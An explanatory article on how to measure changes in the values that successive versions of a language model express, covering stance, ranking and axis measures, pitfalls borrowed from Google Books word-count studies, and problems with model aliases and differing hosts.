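# Measuring how the values a language model expresses change from one version to the next

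## What a shift in expressed values is and how to put it in numbers

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. People ask such programs for facts, but also whether to take a job in another city, whether a country should admit more immigrants, or how frank to be with a friend. Any useful answer to questions like these gives some considerations more weight than others. Developers often replace and retrain their models, and the new version's answer to the same question may give those considerations different weight. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) named this kind of change value drift. It can be deliberate, as when a developer trains a model to flatter less, or it can be an unplanned side effect.

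A measurement of drift means little until we know which two things it compares and what in their answers counts as a value.

### Versions, checkpoints and aliases

What a model writes depends on its weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that training has adjusted. Each fixed set of weights is a version, whether it is a public release, a dated update to that release, or a copy that a customer has trained further on its own examples. Developers also save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. Researchers who have the checkpoints can follow a change as it happens, while outsiders can only compare one finished release with the next.

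The same version of a model can answer the same question differently each time. At every step the model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely pieces. Each version therefore has a spread of possible answers, and value drift is a difference between the spreads of two versions, so a single changed answer does not prove that drift has occurred.

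Most people request commercial models by name, but the same name can refer to different versions over time. Some names are aliases, which the provider can redirect to new weights. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* for July 2026, a request for "gpt-5.6" goes to a model called gpt-5.6-sol. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote in its 2025 *Models overview* documentation that its aliases typically moved to the newest snapshot within a week of release, and it advised customers who needed consistent behavior to name a specific version. Before the 4.6 generation, a full Claude name ended in a date. The newer name claude-sonnet-4-6 has no date and looks like an alias, but Anthropic says it refers to one fixed snapshot. OpenAI's page for *GPT-6 Astra* describes snapshots as a way to lock in a particular version. But on May 28, 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant in both ChatGPT and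 the API without changing its name.

### The stages of training

Training begins with text prediction. The model processes an enormous body of writing, and the training program adjusts the weights to give a higher probability to the words that actually came next. The result is a base model, which continues text but is not yet an assistant. Bhatia and colleagues had to add the word "Response:" after each question to get base models to answer.

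Everything after that is post-training, which turns the base model into one that responds to instructions. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning. Fine-tuning means further training a model on a chosen set of examples. Here, each example pairs an instruction x with a good answer y, and training minimizes −log π(y|x), where π(y|x) is the probability the model gives to that answer. The model learns to imitate the answers, including the values they express, whether or not anyone chose the examples for their values. Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned the same base model on two public datasets built mainly to teach models to follow instructions, and it expressed different opinions depending on the dataset.

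Next comes preference optimization, which works from comparisons. For each prompt there are two answers, one that a rater chose and one that the rater rejected. An older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), uses the comparisons to train a separate reward model that gives any answer a score. It then applies reinforcement learning: the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training program shifts the weights toward answers that score well, with a penalty for straying too far from the starting model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the reward model. It minimizes

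loss = −log σ( β log[π(chosen) / π₀(chosen)] − β log[π(rejected) / π₀(rejected)] )

where π is the model in training, π₀ is the starting model, β is a constant, and σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the chosen answer gains probability, relative to where it started, faster than the rejected one does. A third method, SimPO, drops π₀ altogether. It compares the average log probability per piece of text in the two answers and asks for a fixed margin between them.

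PPO and DPO include the starting model in the objective, and the developer uses a parameter, β, to control how closely the new version stays to it. SimPO has no equivalent setting. With any of the three methods, if the chosen and rejected answers express much the same values, the model learns little about values from the comparison. Bhatia and colleagues give this as the reason standard preference datasets moved their models' opinions so little. Developers also use reinforcement learning with rewards that involve no rater, such as whether a piece of code passes its tests. These rewards don't score opinions on immigration, for example, but training on them may still change the model's answers on the subject.

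### What counts as an expressed value

The working definition of values comes from *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025), an Anthropic study of real conversations with Claude: "normative considerations stated or demonstrated in model responses." Normative means having to do with what is good or what one ought to do. Most values in ordinary answers are demonstrated rather than stated. In one of the study's examples, a user complains that a job does not match the role on paper. Without mentioning a value, an assistant can show that it gives weight to personal agency by suggesting that the user reshape the role, or to professional growth by suggesting that the user learn new skills from the mismatch.

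None of this shows what a model wants. Suppose a developer trains a model to end every medical answer with advice to see a doctor. Every one of those answers now expresses caution, but they don't show whether anything inside the model resembles concern for patients. Huang and colleagues judge values from patterns in the responses and make no claim about the model's intrinsic properties. They also concede that conversations alone cannot fully reveal underlying values. Bhatia and colleagues go further and describe values as latent positions beneath the answers, but they compute every number from the answers, so they too measure expressed values. When a model's expressed values drift, its aims, if it has any, may or may not have changed. A model could also, in principle, change a good deal inside while its answers to a given set of questions stay the same.

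Huang and colleagues had 308,210 conversations that called for subjective judgment. These were private and far too numerous for people to label, so the researchers used a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to label them. A model used this way is called a judge. It attached short labels such as "intellectual curiosity" to each conversation, and human reviewers who checked a sample found that the labels fit 98.8 percent of the time. The labels came to 3,307 distinct values, which is too many to compare one by one, so researchers often use shorter lists that psychologists drew up for people.

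The best known of these is by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. His *Basic Human Values* describes ten values, each with its own goal: self-direction (independent thought and action), stimulation (novelty), hedonism (pleasure), achievement (success by social standards), power (status and control), security, conformity (restraint of impulses that might upset others), tradition, benevolence (the welfare of people one is close to) and universalism (the welfare of all people and of nature). Schwartz arranges them in a circle, with compatible values such as power and achievement next to each other and conflicting values on opposite sides. For example, pursuing novelty tends to undermine tradition. Two dimensions sum up the circle: openness to change versus conservation, and self-enhancement versus self-transcendence. Samples from 67 nations support this arrangement.

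Moral foundations theory is narrower, covering only judgments of right and wrong. It proposes that cultures build their moralities on a few shared intuitions, originally five: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Atari, Haidt and colleagues, 2023) used evidence from 25 populations to split fairness into equality, which concerns equal treatment and equal shares, and proportionality, which concerns reward in line with contribution. (WEIRD societies are Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic.) The paper also introduced a new questionnaire, partly because a test across 27 countries had found that people in different places responded to a short form of the old one in different patterns, so their scores were not comparable. Scores from two versions of a language model could fail to be comparable for the same reason.

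Researchers disagree about whether lists of values made for people suit language models. Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, gave six models a 57-item questionnaire that measures a refined set of 19 Schwartz values, with three items for each value and answers from 1 to 6. People's scores follow a consistent pattern. For example, someone who prizes dominance seldom rates benevolence high as well. The models' scores did not follow the human pattern when the prompt gave a plain instruction, but they did when it told the model to answer as a person who holds a particular value. Huang and colleagues go further and doubt that we can learn much about a model from its score for "valuing hedonism". That objection matters less than it might seem when comparing two versions. The list can serve as a common vocabulary for describing texts even if the psychology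 behind it does not apply to models, provided the judge applies each label to both versions in the same way.

### Stances on a topic

A simpler approach is to record only which side an answer takes. Bhatia and colleagues call this the stance, which can be support, neutral or oppose. The stance is toward the topic, not the wording of the question, so "Yes" in reply to "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" counts as opposition to immigration.

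They collected 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics, and had each model answer every question five times at a temperature of 0.7. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o, read the question, the answer and the topic. The researchers did not just take its verdict. They extracted the probabilities that GPT-4o gave to the three labels, which keeps some record of its hesitation, and they compared a sample of 100 results with human judgment. Averaging over the five answers and then over the 50 questions gives three numbers for the topic:

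v = (probability of support, probability of neutral, probability of oppose)

They define drift magnitude for each stance s as the plain difference between the later version and the earlier one:

M(s) = v_later(s) − v_earlier(s)

The three probabilities add up to one, so the three differences add up to zero, and any two of them determine the third. With checkpoints, we can also measure drift time, the fraction of training steps before a stance's probability comes within the margin of error of its eventual peak or low point. In one small Llama model, for example, the probability of a neutral stance on immigration rose by 0.38, with a drift time of 0.09.

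An average of (0.50, 0, 0.50) could come from a model whose answers are clearly for immigration half the time and clearly against it the other half. It could also come from muddled answers, for each of which the judge gave the two labels similar probabilities. An analyst has to look at the individual answers to tell these cases apart.

Schwartz (2022) distinguishes values, which apply across situations, from attitudes, which concern particular objects. By that standard, a stance on immigration is an attitude, and like any attitude it depends on the trade-off among several values. A model might change its stance on immigration because it now gives security more weight in all its answers, or because its training examples happened to include a batch of essays on border policy. The stance vector would be the same in either case, but in the first, the model's answers on policing, travel or home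 insurance would have changed as well.

### Rankings of values

Schwartz also holds that the relative importance of values guides action, and a ranking measures that relative importance. Researchers can build a ranking from answers to questions in which two values conflict. Zhang and colleagues (2025) described a large set of such questions on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, along with a scale for the answers from 0 (strongly opposing a value) to 6 (strongly favoring it). *Brief explorations in LLM value rankings* (Hua, Engels and colleagues, 2026) took 43,960 of these questions and treated each as a contest between two values.

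In one question, a volunteer helping the police with a cold case asks how to recover files from a wiped hard drive. The two values at stake are legal justice and experience sharing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to give technical guidance and urged the volunteer to work with the official forensic experts. Its response was graded 2 for legal justice and 0 for experience sharing. Legal justice therefore wins the comparison, but the result doesn't show that its grade was below the middle of the scale.

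To turn thousands of contests into one list, Hua and colleagues fit a Bradley–Terry model, the same idea that lies behind chess ratings. Every value gets a strength θ, and the model assumes that

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_A − θ_B))

A fitting program then searches for the strengths that make the observed results most probable. Simple win counts would underrate values that happened to be compared with strong ones, and the fit corrects for this. Hua and colleagues added a term for questions whose wording favors one of the two values. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research group, builds its 2026 rankings more directly, by having each model choose between two options. It presents every pair in both orders to cancel any tendency to favor the first option.

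The usual way to compare the rankings of two versions is Spearman's rank correlation. For n values, let d be the number of places a value has moved. Then

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Identical rankings give a ρ of 1. With five values, swapping the top two gives a Σd² of 2 and a ρ of 0.9, while swapping the top and bottom gives a Σd² of 32 and a ρ of −0.6.

Two versions can rank values identically, giving a ρ of 1, and still differ in how strongly they favor one value over another. Hua and colleagues report that GPT-4.1-mini ranked "dramatic craft" 6th and "narrative restraint" 568th among some 3,300 values, while Grok-4 ranked them 12th and 986th. These rankings are rather alike, but the gap in strength is 1.73 for GPT-4.1-mini and 7.10 for Grok-4. By the formula, craft should win about 85 percent of contests in GPT-4.1-mini and more than 99.9 percent in Grok-4. A new version that doubled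 every gap would keep the same ranking but behave far more rigidly, so it is worth comparing strengths as well as ranks.

Strengths can't show a shift that affects every value equally, because the formula contains only differences, so adding the same amount to every θ changes nothing. Rozen and colleagues' questionnaire scores have the same limitation because they subtract each respondent's overall average, as is standard with human respondents. If a newer version rates every value a full point higher, its centered scores don't change. A single ranking also describes some models better than others. Hua and colleagues held back a tenth of the contests and used the rest to predict them. Their predictions were right 88.1 percent of the time for Grok-4 and 62.4 percent for o4-mini, compared with 50 percent by chance. A change in the order of o4-mini's ranking would therefore be weak evidence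 that o4-mini had changed.

### Positions on an axis

A third kind of measure gives up on individual values and looks at which ones travel together. In Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* (2026), a judge marked each of 339 values as present or absent in 309,815 conversations. Answers with the label "warm" often also had "encouraging," and less often "rigorous." A statistical technique known as dimensionality reduction uses such patterns to squeeze the 339 columns into a few axes, each a number line with one group of values at either end, such as warmth and rigor. Every conversation gets a position on the line, and a version's position is

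(average for the version − average for all conversations) / standard deviation of all conversations

The standard deviation measures how widely conversations scatter, so the result is in units of normal variation. On the axis from deference to caution, Claude Opus 4.7 was 0.24 standard deviations toward caution and Opus 4.6 was 0.09 toward deference, a gap of 0.33. If conversations with both models follow bell curves of equal width, a random conversation with Opus 4.7 will be more cautious than a random one with Opus 4.6 about 59% of the time. That difference is too small to notice in a handful of chats, but it may matter across millions of users.

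Zero on this scale is the average of the models in the pool. If Anthropic added a very cautious fourth model, the scores of the existing three would all shift toward deference even though their weights had not changed. Anyone who tracks drift this way therefore has to keep the original axes, average and standard deviation and use them to score each new version. Anthropic's four axes also cover only 15 percent of the variation in expressed values, so a shift in the remaining 85 percent could go undetected.

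### One change, several answers

Suppose an older version's stances on a topic, in the order support, neutral, oppose, are (0.40, 0.20, 0.40), and a newer version's are (0.15, 0.70, 0.15).

| Quantity | Older version | Newer version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support | 0.40 | 0.15 | −0.25 |
| Neutral | 0.20 | 0.70 | +0.50 |
| Oppose | 0.40 | 0.15 | −0.25 |
| Support minus oppose | 0 | 0 | 0 |
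| Support as a share of answers that take a side | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

Two analysts can both do the arithmetic correctly and still disagree about whether the model drifted, because they use different measures. Support minus oppose, a reasonable way to express political lean, shows no drift between the two versions. Neutrality shows a huge one, since the older version took a side in four out of five answers and the newer one does so in fewer than one in three.

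The other measures do not distinguish the two versions. With support scored as +1, neutral as 0 and oppose as −1, the average position is zero for both. A Bradley–Terry fit, which treats each answer that takes a side as a contest between two values and leaves out the neutral ones, gives the values equal strength in both versions because each wins half the time. Tracking only neutrality can also miss a shift. If the stances had gone from (0.40, 0.20, 0.40) to (0.60, 0.20, 0.20), the neutral share would have stayed at 0.20 while support minus opposition rose from 0 to 0.40.

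The right measure depends on the concern. Support minus oppose is the one to use if the concern is that a new version will push its users toward one side of a dispute, and the neutral share if it is that the model has stopped giving opinions. If there is no specific concern, half the sum of the absolute changes is a reasonable general measure, which is 0.50 here.

Analysts must write down the quantity, the topics and the size of change that would count as drift before anyone looks at the newer version's answers. They should not compute all of these measures and then choose one. Eleven topics and three stances already yield 33 drift magnitudes, and the largest will look notable even if little has changed. In the example above, a developer who wants to announce that a model's politics are unchanged can find a respectable statistic to support that claim, and a critic can find one that contradicts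 it.

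## What studies of values in old books got right and wrong

Psychologists looked for changing values in books before there were chatbots to compare. In 2009 Google released word counts from about 5 million scanned books, most of them from university libraries, and larger sets followed in 2012 and 2020. The files list how many times each n-gram, a string of one to five words, occurs in the books of each year. Dividing a word's count by the total number of words for that year gives its relative frequency, which anyone can plot across two centuries in a few seconds.

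To infer values from a plot of how often books mention honesty over time, a researcher has to assume that when authors write less about honesty, it matters less to the people around them. That may be true, but the decline could also appear because Google scanned fewer sermons from the later decades. The debate over these explanations is useful to anyone comparing two versions of a language model, because most of the same mistakes are possible there.

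### Words for the self, for virtue and for morality

In *Increases in Individualistic Words and Phrases in American Books, 1960–2008*, Twenge, Campbell and Gentile (2012) asked whether American books had become more individualistic. They thought a word list they wrote themselves might be biased toward the answer they expected, so they paid 53 adults on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, to suggest words that express individualism or communalism. Other participants rated the suggestions, and the researchers kept the top 20 of each kind. The individualistic list included "unique," "self" and "loner," and the communal list included "community," "team" and "tribe."

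Individualistic words made up 0.096 percent of all words in the books of 1960 and 0.115 percent in 2008, a rise of about a fifth. Communal words rose by about a tenth. In a second test with phrases, individualistic ones such as "all about me" went from 0.000093 to 0.00016 percent and communal ones such as "sense of community" from 0.00032 to 0.00057 percent, so the communal phrases grew slightly more in proportion. Twenge and colleagues preferred a regression that used both lists to predict the year of publication, in which nearly all the predictive power came from the individualistic words. But this shows that the use of individualistic words tracked the year more closely, not that it rose more.

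Twenge and colleagues also reported an effect size, d, of 3.02 for the individualistic words. Psychologists usually call 0.8 large. But this d is the rise from 1960 to 2008 divided by the standard deviation of the 49 yearly values, and the rise itself creates most of that standard deviation. Any series that climbs in a straight line for 49 years has a d of about 3.4, whether it doubles or grows by 0.1%. The percentages are much more informative. Twenge and colleagues did warn that people in 2012 would naturally think of words popular in 2012, and that this "recency effect" probably explained a major part of the increase. They said a d of about 0.5 was closer to the truth.

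Kesebir and Kesebir (2012) reported in *The cultural salience of moral character and virtue declined in twentieth century America* that general moral terms such as "virtue," "decency" and "conscience" had become rarer in American books. They also tracked words for fifty specific virtues, including honesty and kindness, and the use of 74 percent of them declined significantly over the century. A word count cannot distinguish a book that praises honesty from one that mocks it, so the finding is only about how often authors mentioned virtues.

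Wheeler, McGrath and Haslam (2019), in *Twentieth century morality*, objected that earlier studies looked only for straight-line rises and falls. They tracked 304 words and word stems through English-language books from 1900 to 2007. The terms came from a dictionary that psychologists had built for the five moral foundations, with a sixth list for general morality ("good," "evil," "wrong"). They expressed each term's frequency in each year as a percentage of its highest yearly frequency, then averaged the terms in each list, so that a rare word counted as much as a common one.

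General moral language in books fell steeply from 1900 until about 1980, then rose just as steeply. Words about purity followed almost the same path. Words about harm and care declined gently until about 1960, apart from brief rises around the two world wars, and climbed after 1980. Words about authority peaked in the late 1960s, and words about loyalty rose throughout the century.

Wheeler and colleagues also split each list at random into two halves and checked whether the halves rose and fell together, which many studies of this kind don't do. For five of the lists the agreement was 0.90 or higher, where 1 is perfect. For fairness it was −0.82, meaning that one half tended to rise while the other fell, so the average line for fairness has no clear meaning. They warned that the line was risky to interpret, but they still relied on it when they divided the century into periods, counting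 fairness among three foundations that rose together from the end of the Second World War to about 1968.

The loyalty line has a related problem. Positive loyalty words, such as "family," "group" and "nation," rose until about 1970 and then slipped. Negative ones, such as "enemy," "foreign" and "terrorist," were flat or falling until the mid-1960s and then rose sharply. Adding the two sets together produces a steady rise that neither shows on its own. The count also ignores context, so a chemistry textbook that mentions a hydroxyl group adds to the loyalty score.

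Later work disagrees with Wheeler and colleagues about the direction of the overall trend. *The impact of terrorist attacks on cultural values as expressed in books* (Hart, Chiu and Epstein, 2024) used longer, revised word lists for the same five foundations and found that moral language generally increased over the twentieth century in American, British and Spanish-language books. Its word lists, books and correction for changes in the corpus all differ from those of Wheeler and colleagues. To make the correction, Hart and colleagues subtracted the trend in very common words, such as "the", from the trend in moral words. But "the" became rarer between the 1950s and the 1980s, and subtracting a falling trend makes the trend in moral words look more upward, which may explain part of the disagreement.

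### Lists written in the present

Ted Underwood, a literary scholar at the University of Illinois, criticized both 2012 studies within weeks. In *How not to do things with words* (Underwood, 2012), he argued that people today cannot list the words that stood for morality in 1900, however carefully a researcher recruits them, because earlier periods divided experience differently. A modern list of leadership words might contain "professional." Homer saw nothing noble in working for hire, but "loud-voiced" was high praise for Achilles, whose men had to hear him in battle. Underwood suspected that "professional" was also a moral word that the virtue study had missed. If authors in 1990 called people "professional" where authors in 1900 had called them "upright," a count based on old-fashioned virtue words would show the decline of "upright" but not the rise of the word that replaced it.

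He preferred the method of Ryan Heuser and Long Le-Khac, who began with groups of words that occurred together in nineteenth-century novels and followed those groups over time. Koplenig (2015), in *A fully data-driven method to identify (correlated) changes in diachronic corpora*, used no starting list. His method compares the counts of every word in two periods and picks out the words that changed most. This guards against a slanted list, but someone still has to decide how those words relate to values.

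Underwood's other complaint was that nobody knew which genres were in Google's corpus. A fall in the frequency of the word "fidelity" might mean only that publishers had stopped printing conduct books. The split-half check that Wheeler and colleagues ran does not rule this out, because if religious books make up a shrinking share of the corpus, all the purity words will become less frequent together and the list will still look consistent.

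### The surge in "cognitive distortions"

That complaint became a public dispute in 2021. Cognitive distortions are habits of thought that therapists associate with depression and anxiety, such as seeing everything in black and white or assuming that others think badly of you. In *Historical language records reveal a surge of cognitive distortions in recent decades*, Bollen, ten Thij and colleagues (2021) used 241 short English phrases that a panel of therapists and linguists had chosen as markers of such thinking, including "I am a," "everyone thinks" and "still feels." Each phrase is counted regardless of what follows it, so "I am a lady" scores the same as "I am a loser." Earlier research had found that people with depression used these phrases more often than a random sample of people did.

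The researchers counted the phrases, and Spanish and German translations of them, in more than 14 million books. They divided each year's count by an estimate of the number of sentences and converted the result to standard deviations above or below the average for 1895 to 2019. In American books, the phrases declined for most of the century, reached a low in 1978, and then climbed to almost two standard deviations above their levels since the 1900s. In Spanish books, they began to rise in 1984. In German books, they peaked around both world wars, stayed flat for decades, and jumped in 2007.

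Bollen and colleagues knew that the corpus might have caused the rise in distortion phrases, so they built a null model, an estimate of what the graph would look like if nothing of interest had happened. They drew 10,000 sets of 241 random phrases from the same corpus, matched to the real list in length. In recent decades the distortion phrases rose well above the range of the random sets.

Three days after publication, the historian Benjamin Schmidt wrote on Twitter that everything in the paper came from a change in which books Google included. Broadstreet's *Friends Don't Let Friends Use Google NGrams* (2021) explains the argument. Google scanned older books in libraries but got newer ones from publishers it had agreements with, and the change brought in far more fiction. Characters in novels talk about themselves and guess at what others think. Schmidt says that words like "toes" and "hair"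 are also more common in fiction. The use of "thou" and "thee" spiked around 2016, apparently because publishers were selling so many reprints of old books. Benzon (2021), in a blog post with the same title as the paper, quotes Schmidt's complaint that the latest corpus was "basically undocumented," although academic articles had accompanied the earlier two.

The objection appeared in November as a letter to the journal, *Uncontrolled corpus composition drives an apparent surge in cognitive distortions* (Schmidt, Piantadosi and Mahowald, 2021). In its regression, words that were relatively common in fiction tended to rise more. The letter also showed that the distortion phrases rose and fell in frequency with their individual words.

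Bollen, ten Thij and colleagues (2021), in *Reply to Schmidt et al.*, called the second result predictable, since the phrase "completely bad" contains both "completely" and "bad." They conceded that their phrases were about 43 percent more common in fiction than in English books overall, and that a shift toward fiction would therefore raise the count. But they calculated that the growth of fiction from 1980 to 2019 would produce a rise of only 16 percent, much less than they had observed. They also said their null model controlled for changes in the corpus. When they subtracted the counts in Google's fiction corpus from the English ones and reran the analysis, the curves hardly changed.

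The null model does not work as intended, because random phrases come from every kind of book and so show what happened to an average phrase. When fiction takes up more of the corpus, phrases that are common in fiction will become more frequent relative to that average, even if novelists and engineers don't change how they write. A fair comparison would need random phrases that were also 43 percent more common in fiction.

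The 16 percent is also hard to judge, because the reply never gives the observed rise as a percentage and the graphs are in standard deviations. For a phrase whose frequency has a standard deviation of 8 percent of its average, a 16 percent rise would be two standard deviations, about as large as the American surge. The point about "completely bad" gets the causation backwards for single words. "I am a" makes up only a small fraction of all uses of "I," so it can't explain the rise in "I." More first-person writing of any sort would raise the frequency of both, even if people's thinking were no more distorted than before.

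The rerun without fiction is much better evidence. If novels had caused the whole surge, removing them should have flattened it. But the rerun depends on Google's fiction labels. *The rise and fall of rationality in language* (Scheffer, van de Leemput and colleagues, 2021), which Bollen co-authored, appeared a month later. Scheffer and colleagues acknowledged that what remains after the subtraction cannot be considered free of fiction, and estimated that fiction's share of the corpus had grown from about 5 percent before 1975 to about 35 percent. In their own study of words related to intuition and emotion, the recent rise was weaker outside fiction but still present. Subtracting novels also leaves in memoirs and self-help books, which are full of the phrase "I am a."

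Schmidt and colleagues were right that the mix of books had changed in a way that inflates the count. Schmidt's first claim, that this explains the whole rise, goes beyond the evidence. Bollen and colleagues showed that the books Google labels as fiction cannot account for all of it. They did not show that the rest comes from a change in how people think, let alone that societies have become more depressed, and they admitted in the original paper that the link between their phrases and social wellbeing was uncertain.

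The German jump in 2007 shows that the date of a change does little to establish its cause. Bollen and colleagues connected the jump with the start of the Great Recession, but according to Scheffer and colleagues, Google switched from libraries to publishers as its source of books after 2004 to 2007. Hart and colleagues found that words for fear began a rapid climb in 2006, which they read as a delayed effect of the attacks of September 11, 2001. It may be, but 2006 falls in the same window, so the change of source could also explain the climb.

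### Other ways to go wrong

Pechenick, Danforth and Dodds (2015) pointed out in *Characterizing the Google Books Corpus* that Google's corpus resembles a library with one copy of each book. A bestseller and a book that nobody read have equal weight, so one prolific author can shift the word frequencies. Upton Sinclair published 11 novels about Lanny Budd between 1940 and 1953, and for most of the Second World War "Lanny" appears more often in the fiction corpus than "Hitler."

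Pechenick and colleagues also found that scientific writing took up a growing share of the corpus during the twentieth century. "Figure" with a capital F, as in the caption of a chart, became more common than "figure" in the 1960s. Between the 1950s and the 1980s, the opening and closing parentheses changed in frequency more than any other symbols. Even the first version of the fiction corpus contained so much medical literature that "patients" was among the words that grew most. The second version was much cleaner, and Pechenick and colleagues recommended that researchers either use only that version or correct for the biases of the full corpus.

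A growing share of scientific writing in the corpus would by itself make moral words rarer, so it could explain some of the decline that Wheeler and colleagues and the Kesebirs reported. It can't easily explain why loyalty and harm words became more common in the same books. It also undermines a well-known claim that modern culture forgets the past faster, which researchers based on how quickly mentions of a given year decline. Scientists cite recent papers by year, so more scientific writing means more mentions of recent years. In the fiction set, which is less affected by scientific writing, the peaks in mentions of each new year do not keep growing.

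Outsiders can't properly correct for such shifts in the sample because Google, to avoid breaking copyright law, published the counts without any information about which books they came from. Koplenig's *The Impact of Lacking Metadata for the Measurement of Cultural and Linguistic Change* examines the claim that Nazi censorship shows in how seldom German books mention certain people. Mentions could also drop because the sample for those years contains different books. The same problem could affect the wartime peaks that Bollen and colleagues offered as proof that their phrases work, since those peaks come from German books of the same period.

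Long trends can also mislead, because two quantities that both rise for a century will correlate strongly even if they are unrelated. Koplenig and Müller-Spitzer (2016), in *Population Size Predicts Lexical Diversity, but so Does the Mean Sea Level*, found that in five of seven languages, the variety of words in books closely followed the size of the country's population. They got a similar result when they replaced population with global sea level. A simple safeguard is to correlate the year-to-year changes, which should also move together if the link is real. But a single turning point has too few changes to test. The reversal around 1980 has been attributed to Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher, to stagnating wages and to neoliberal policy, and the graphs fit all of these explanations about equally well.

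Words also change meaning, but a count treats uses of "gay" in 1900 and 2000 as the same. Bollen and colleagues argued that their phrases were fairly safe from this problem because they consist of very common words. They relied on a law proposed by Hamilton, Leskovec and Jurafsky in 2016, which says that common words change meaning most slowly. Hamilton and colleagues had represented each word as a list of numbers computed from the words that appear near it, and measured how much those numbers changed from decade to decade.

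A year later, Dubossarsky, Weinshall and Grossman tested the law in *Outta Control*. They shuffled the texts among the time periods, so that no word could have changed its meaning from one period to the next. When they repeated the measurement, much of the pattern was still there. Rare words supply few examples, so their measurements are noisy, and the noise looks like a change in meaning. The effects behind two other proposed laws also shrank when compared with the shuffled texts. Very common words may still be fairly stable in meaning, but the measured pattern is poor evidence for it.

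### Checks against something other than books

A good way to settle these disputes would be to take one value in one country and compare how it changed in books with how it changed in repeated surveys over the same years. Twenge and colleagues came close to this when they noted that their result agreed with studies in which later generations of Americans scored higher on individualistic traits. But as the sea-level example showed, a shared upward trend is weak support, and they acknowledged a debate over whether the generational change was real.

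Scheffer and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Thomas Hills and others to validate the link between books and public feeling. Hills and colleagues built an index of how pleasant the words in books are and compared it with answers to the Eurobarometer, a European opinion survey, from the 1970s onward. This does test the index against survey data, but only on how happy people are, and people could become happier without changing their views on honesty or loyalty.

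Other checks use different texts. Scheffer and colleagues found the same reversal in the balance of intuition and rationality words in the *New York Times*, which can't be a result of Google's deals with publishers. They also compared books with Google searches from 2004 to 2019 and found that a word's trends in the two were positively correlated more often than chance would predict. But people search for what interests them, whatever their opinion of it. Younes and Reips (2019), in *Guideline for improving the reliability of Google Ngram studies*, recommend repeating an analysis in the fiction corpus, and Hart and colleagues did so. This test is easy and useful because the balance between fiction and nonfiction can't affect it, although the kinds of fiction in the corpus can still change.

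### The same problems in model versions

Most of these problems recur when the texts come from two versions of a language model.

| Threat in book studies | Counterpart in model versions |
|---|---|
| The mix of books changes | Users bring different requests to the newer version |
| An unread book counts as much as a bestseller | A test set gives rare and everyday questions equal weight |
| One prolific author moves the totals | One topic or template supplies many of the test questions |
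| Google does not list the books | The provider does not disclose new weights or hidden instructions |
| People today write the word list | Researchers build the list of values from one version's answers |
| Words change their meaning | The same stock phrase does a different job in the newer version |
| Unrelated trends correlate | Answer length and a value score both rise with each release |
| A "law" persists in shuffled texts | Two samples from an unchanged model seem to differ |

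The comparison with old books fails in one important respect, because researchers can't ask an author who died in 1910 to write about honesty again. They can ask a language model the same question as many times as they like while the provider keeps that version available, and they can ask its successor the identical question. Using a fixed set of questions removes the changing mix, which Bollen and Schmidt could only argue about how to correct for. Repeated answers from one version also show directly how much it varies when nothing has changed, which shuffling texts could only approximate. Researchers lose the first of these advantages when they study real conversations, as Anthropic did with its Claude models, because users choose the questions and may choose different ones after an update.

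## Fixing the versions and keeping their answers

Researchers can put the same question to two versions of a model only while both are still running and only if each request reaches the version it names, and either condition can fail. For *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) had four models act as a venture capital fund in September 2025 and decide how much to invest in a startup, varying only the founder's name and university. A year later, Facchini could reach only one of them. Google and Mistral had retired theirs, and the company hosting DeepSeek-V3.1 had withdrawn it from the service the study used. OpenAI's gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 was still available under its dated name, so Facchini sent it the same 5,400 requests, byte for byte.

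Its answers had shifted. The premium for founders from elite universities fell from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations, and a premium of 0.30 for French names over White American ones disappeared. With only 36 founder names, none of the nine shifts tested is statistically significant on its own after a strict correction for multiple testing. The evidence for a change is a joint test of all nine (p = 0.005), and such tests give false positives more often with so few names. But a repeat five weeks after the second round gave nearly the same results as that round, so the model's ordinary variation is probably too small to explain the difference. Something behind the model's name probably did change, but the answers aren't enough to identify what.

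### Names that redirect

A dated identifier is still much safer than an alias. Google replaces the model behind aliases such as gemini-flash-latest with every new release, after two weeks' notice by email. It says only that stable models, which have specific names such as gemini-3.5-flash, "usually don't change." According to Facchini, Google began sending requests for gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash on October 8, 2026. Resellers also redirect requests. Databricks scheduled a redirect from Gemini 3.6 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash for November 19, 2026. Anyone who tested "Gemini 3.6 Flash" on Databricks in October and again in December, to measure how much an unchanged model varies, would have compared two different models.

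Many APIs, the interfaces through which programs send requests to a model, return the name of the model that answered. Researchers should save that name and check it against the one they requested. This check shows when a request was redirected to a model with a different name, but it misses changes made under the same name. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* warns that even when the weights behind a model ID stay fixed, the software around the model, including safety classifiers and sampling logic, can change and occasionally alter behavior slightly.

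### The same weights on different hosts

When a developer publishes a model's weights, any company can host the model, and hosts run it in different ways. Many save money by storing each weight with fewer bits, which slightly changes the model's probabilities. *Forty Questions* (2026) audited hosts on OpenRouter, a marketplace that routes each request to one of several companies. The hosts declared between 4 and 16 bits per weight, or did not say, and prices for the same model differed by a factor of up to thirty. *DiFR* (2025) compared the output of several hosts of Llama 3.1 8B with that of a local 16-bit copy, using about half a million tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per host. Some hosts matched the copy much more closely than others.

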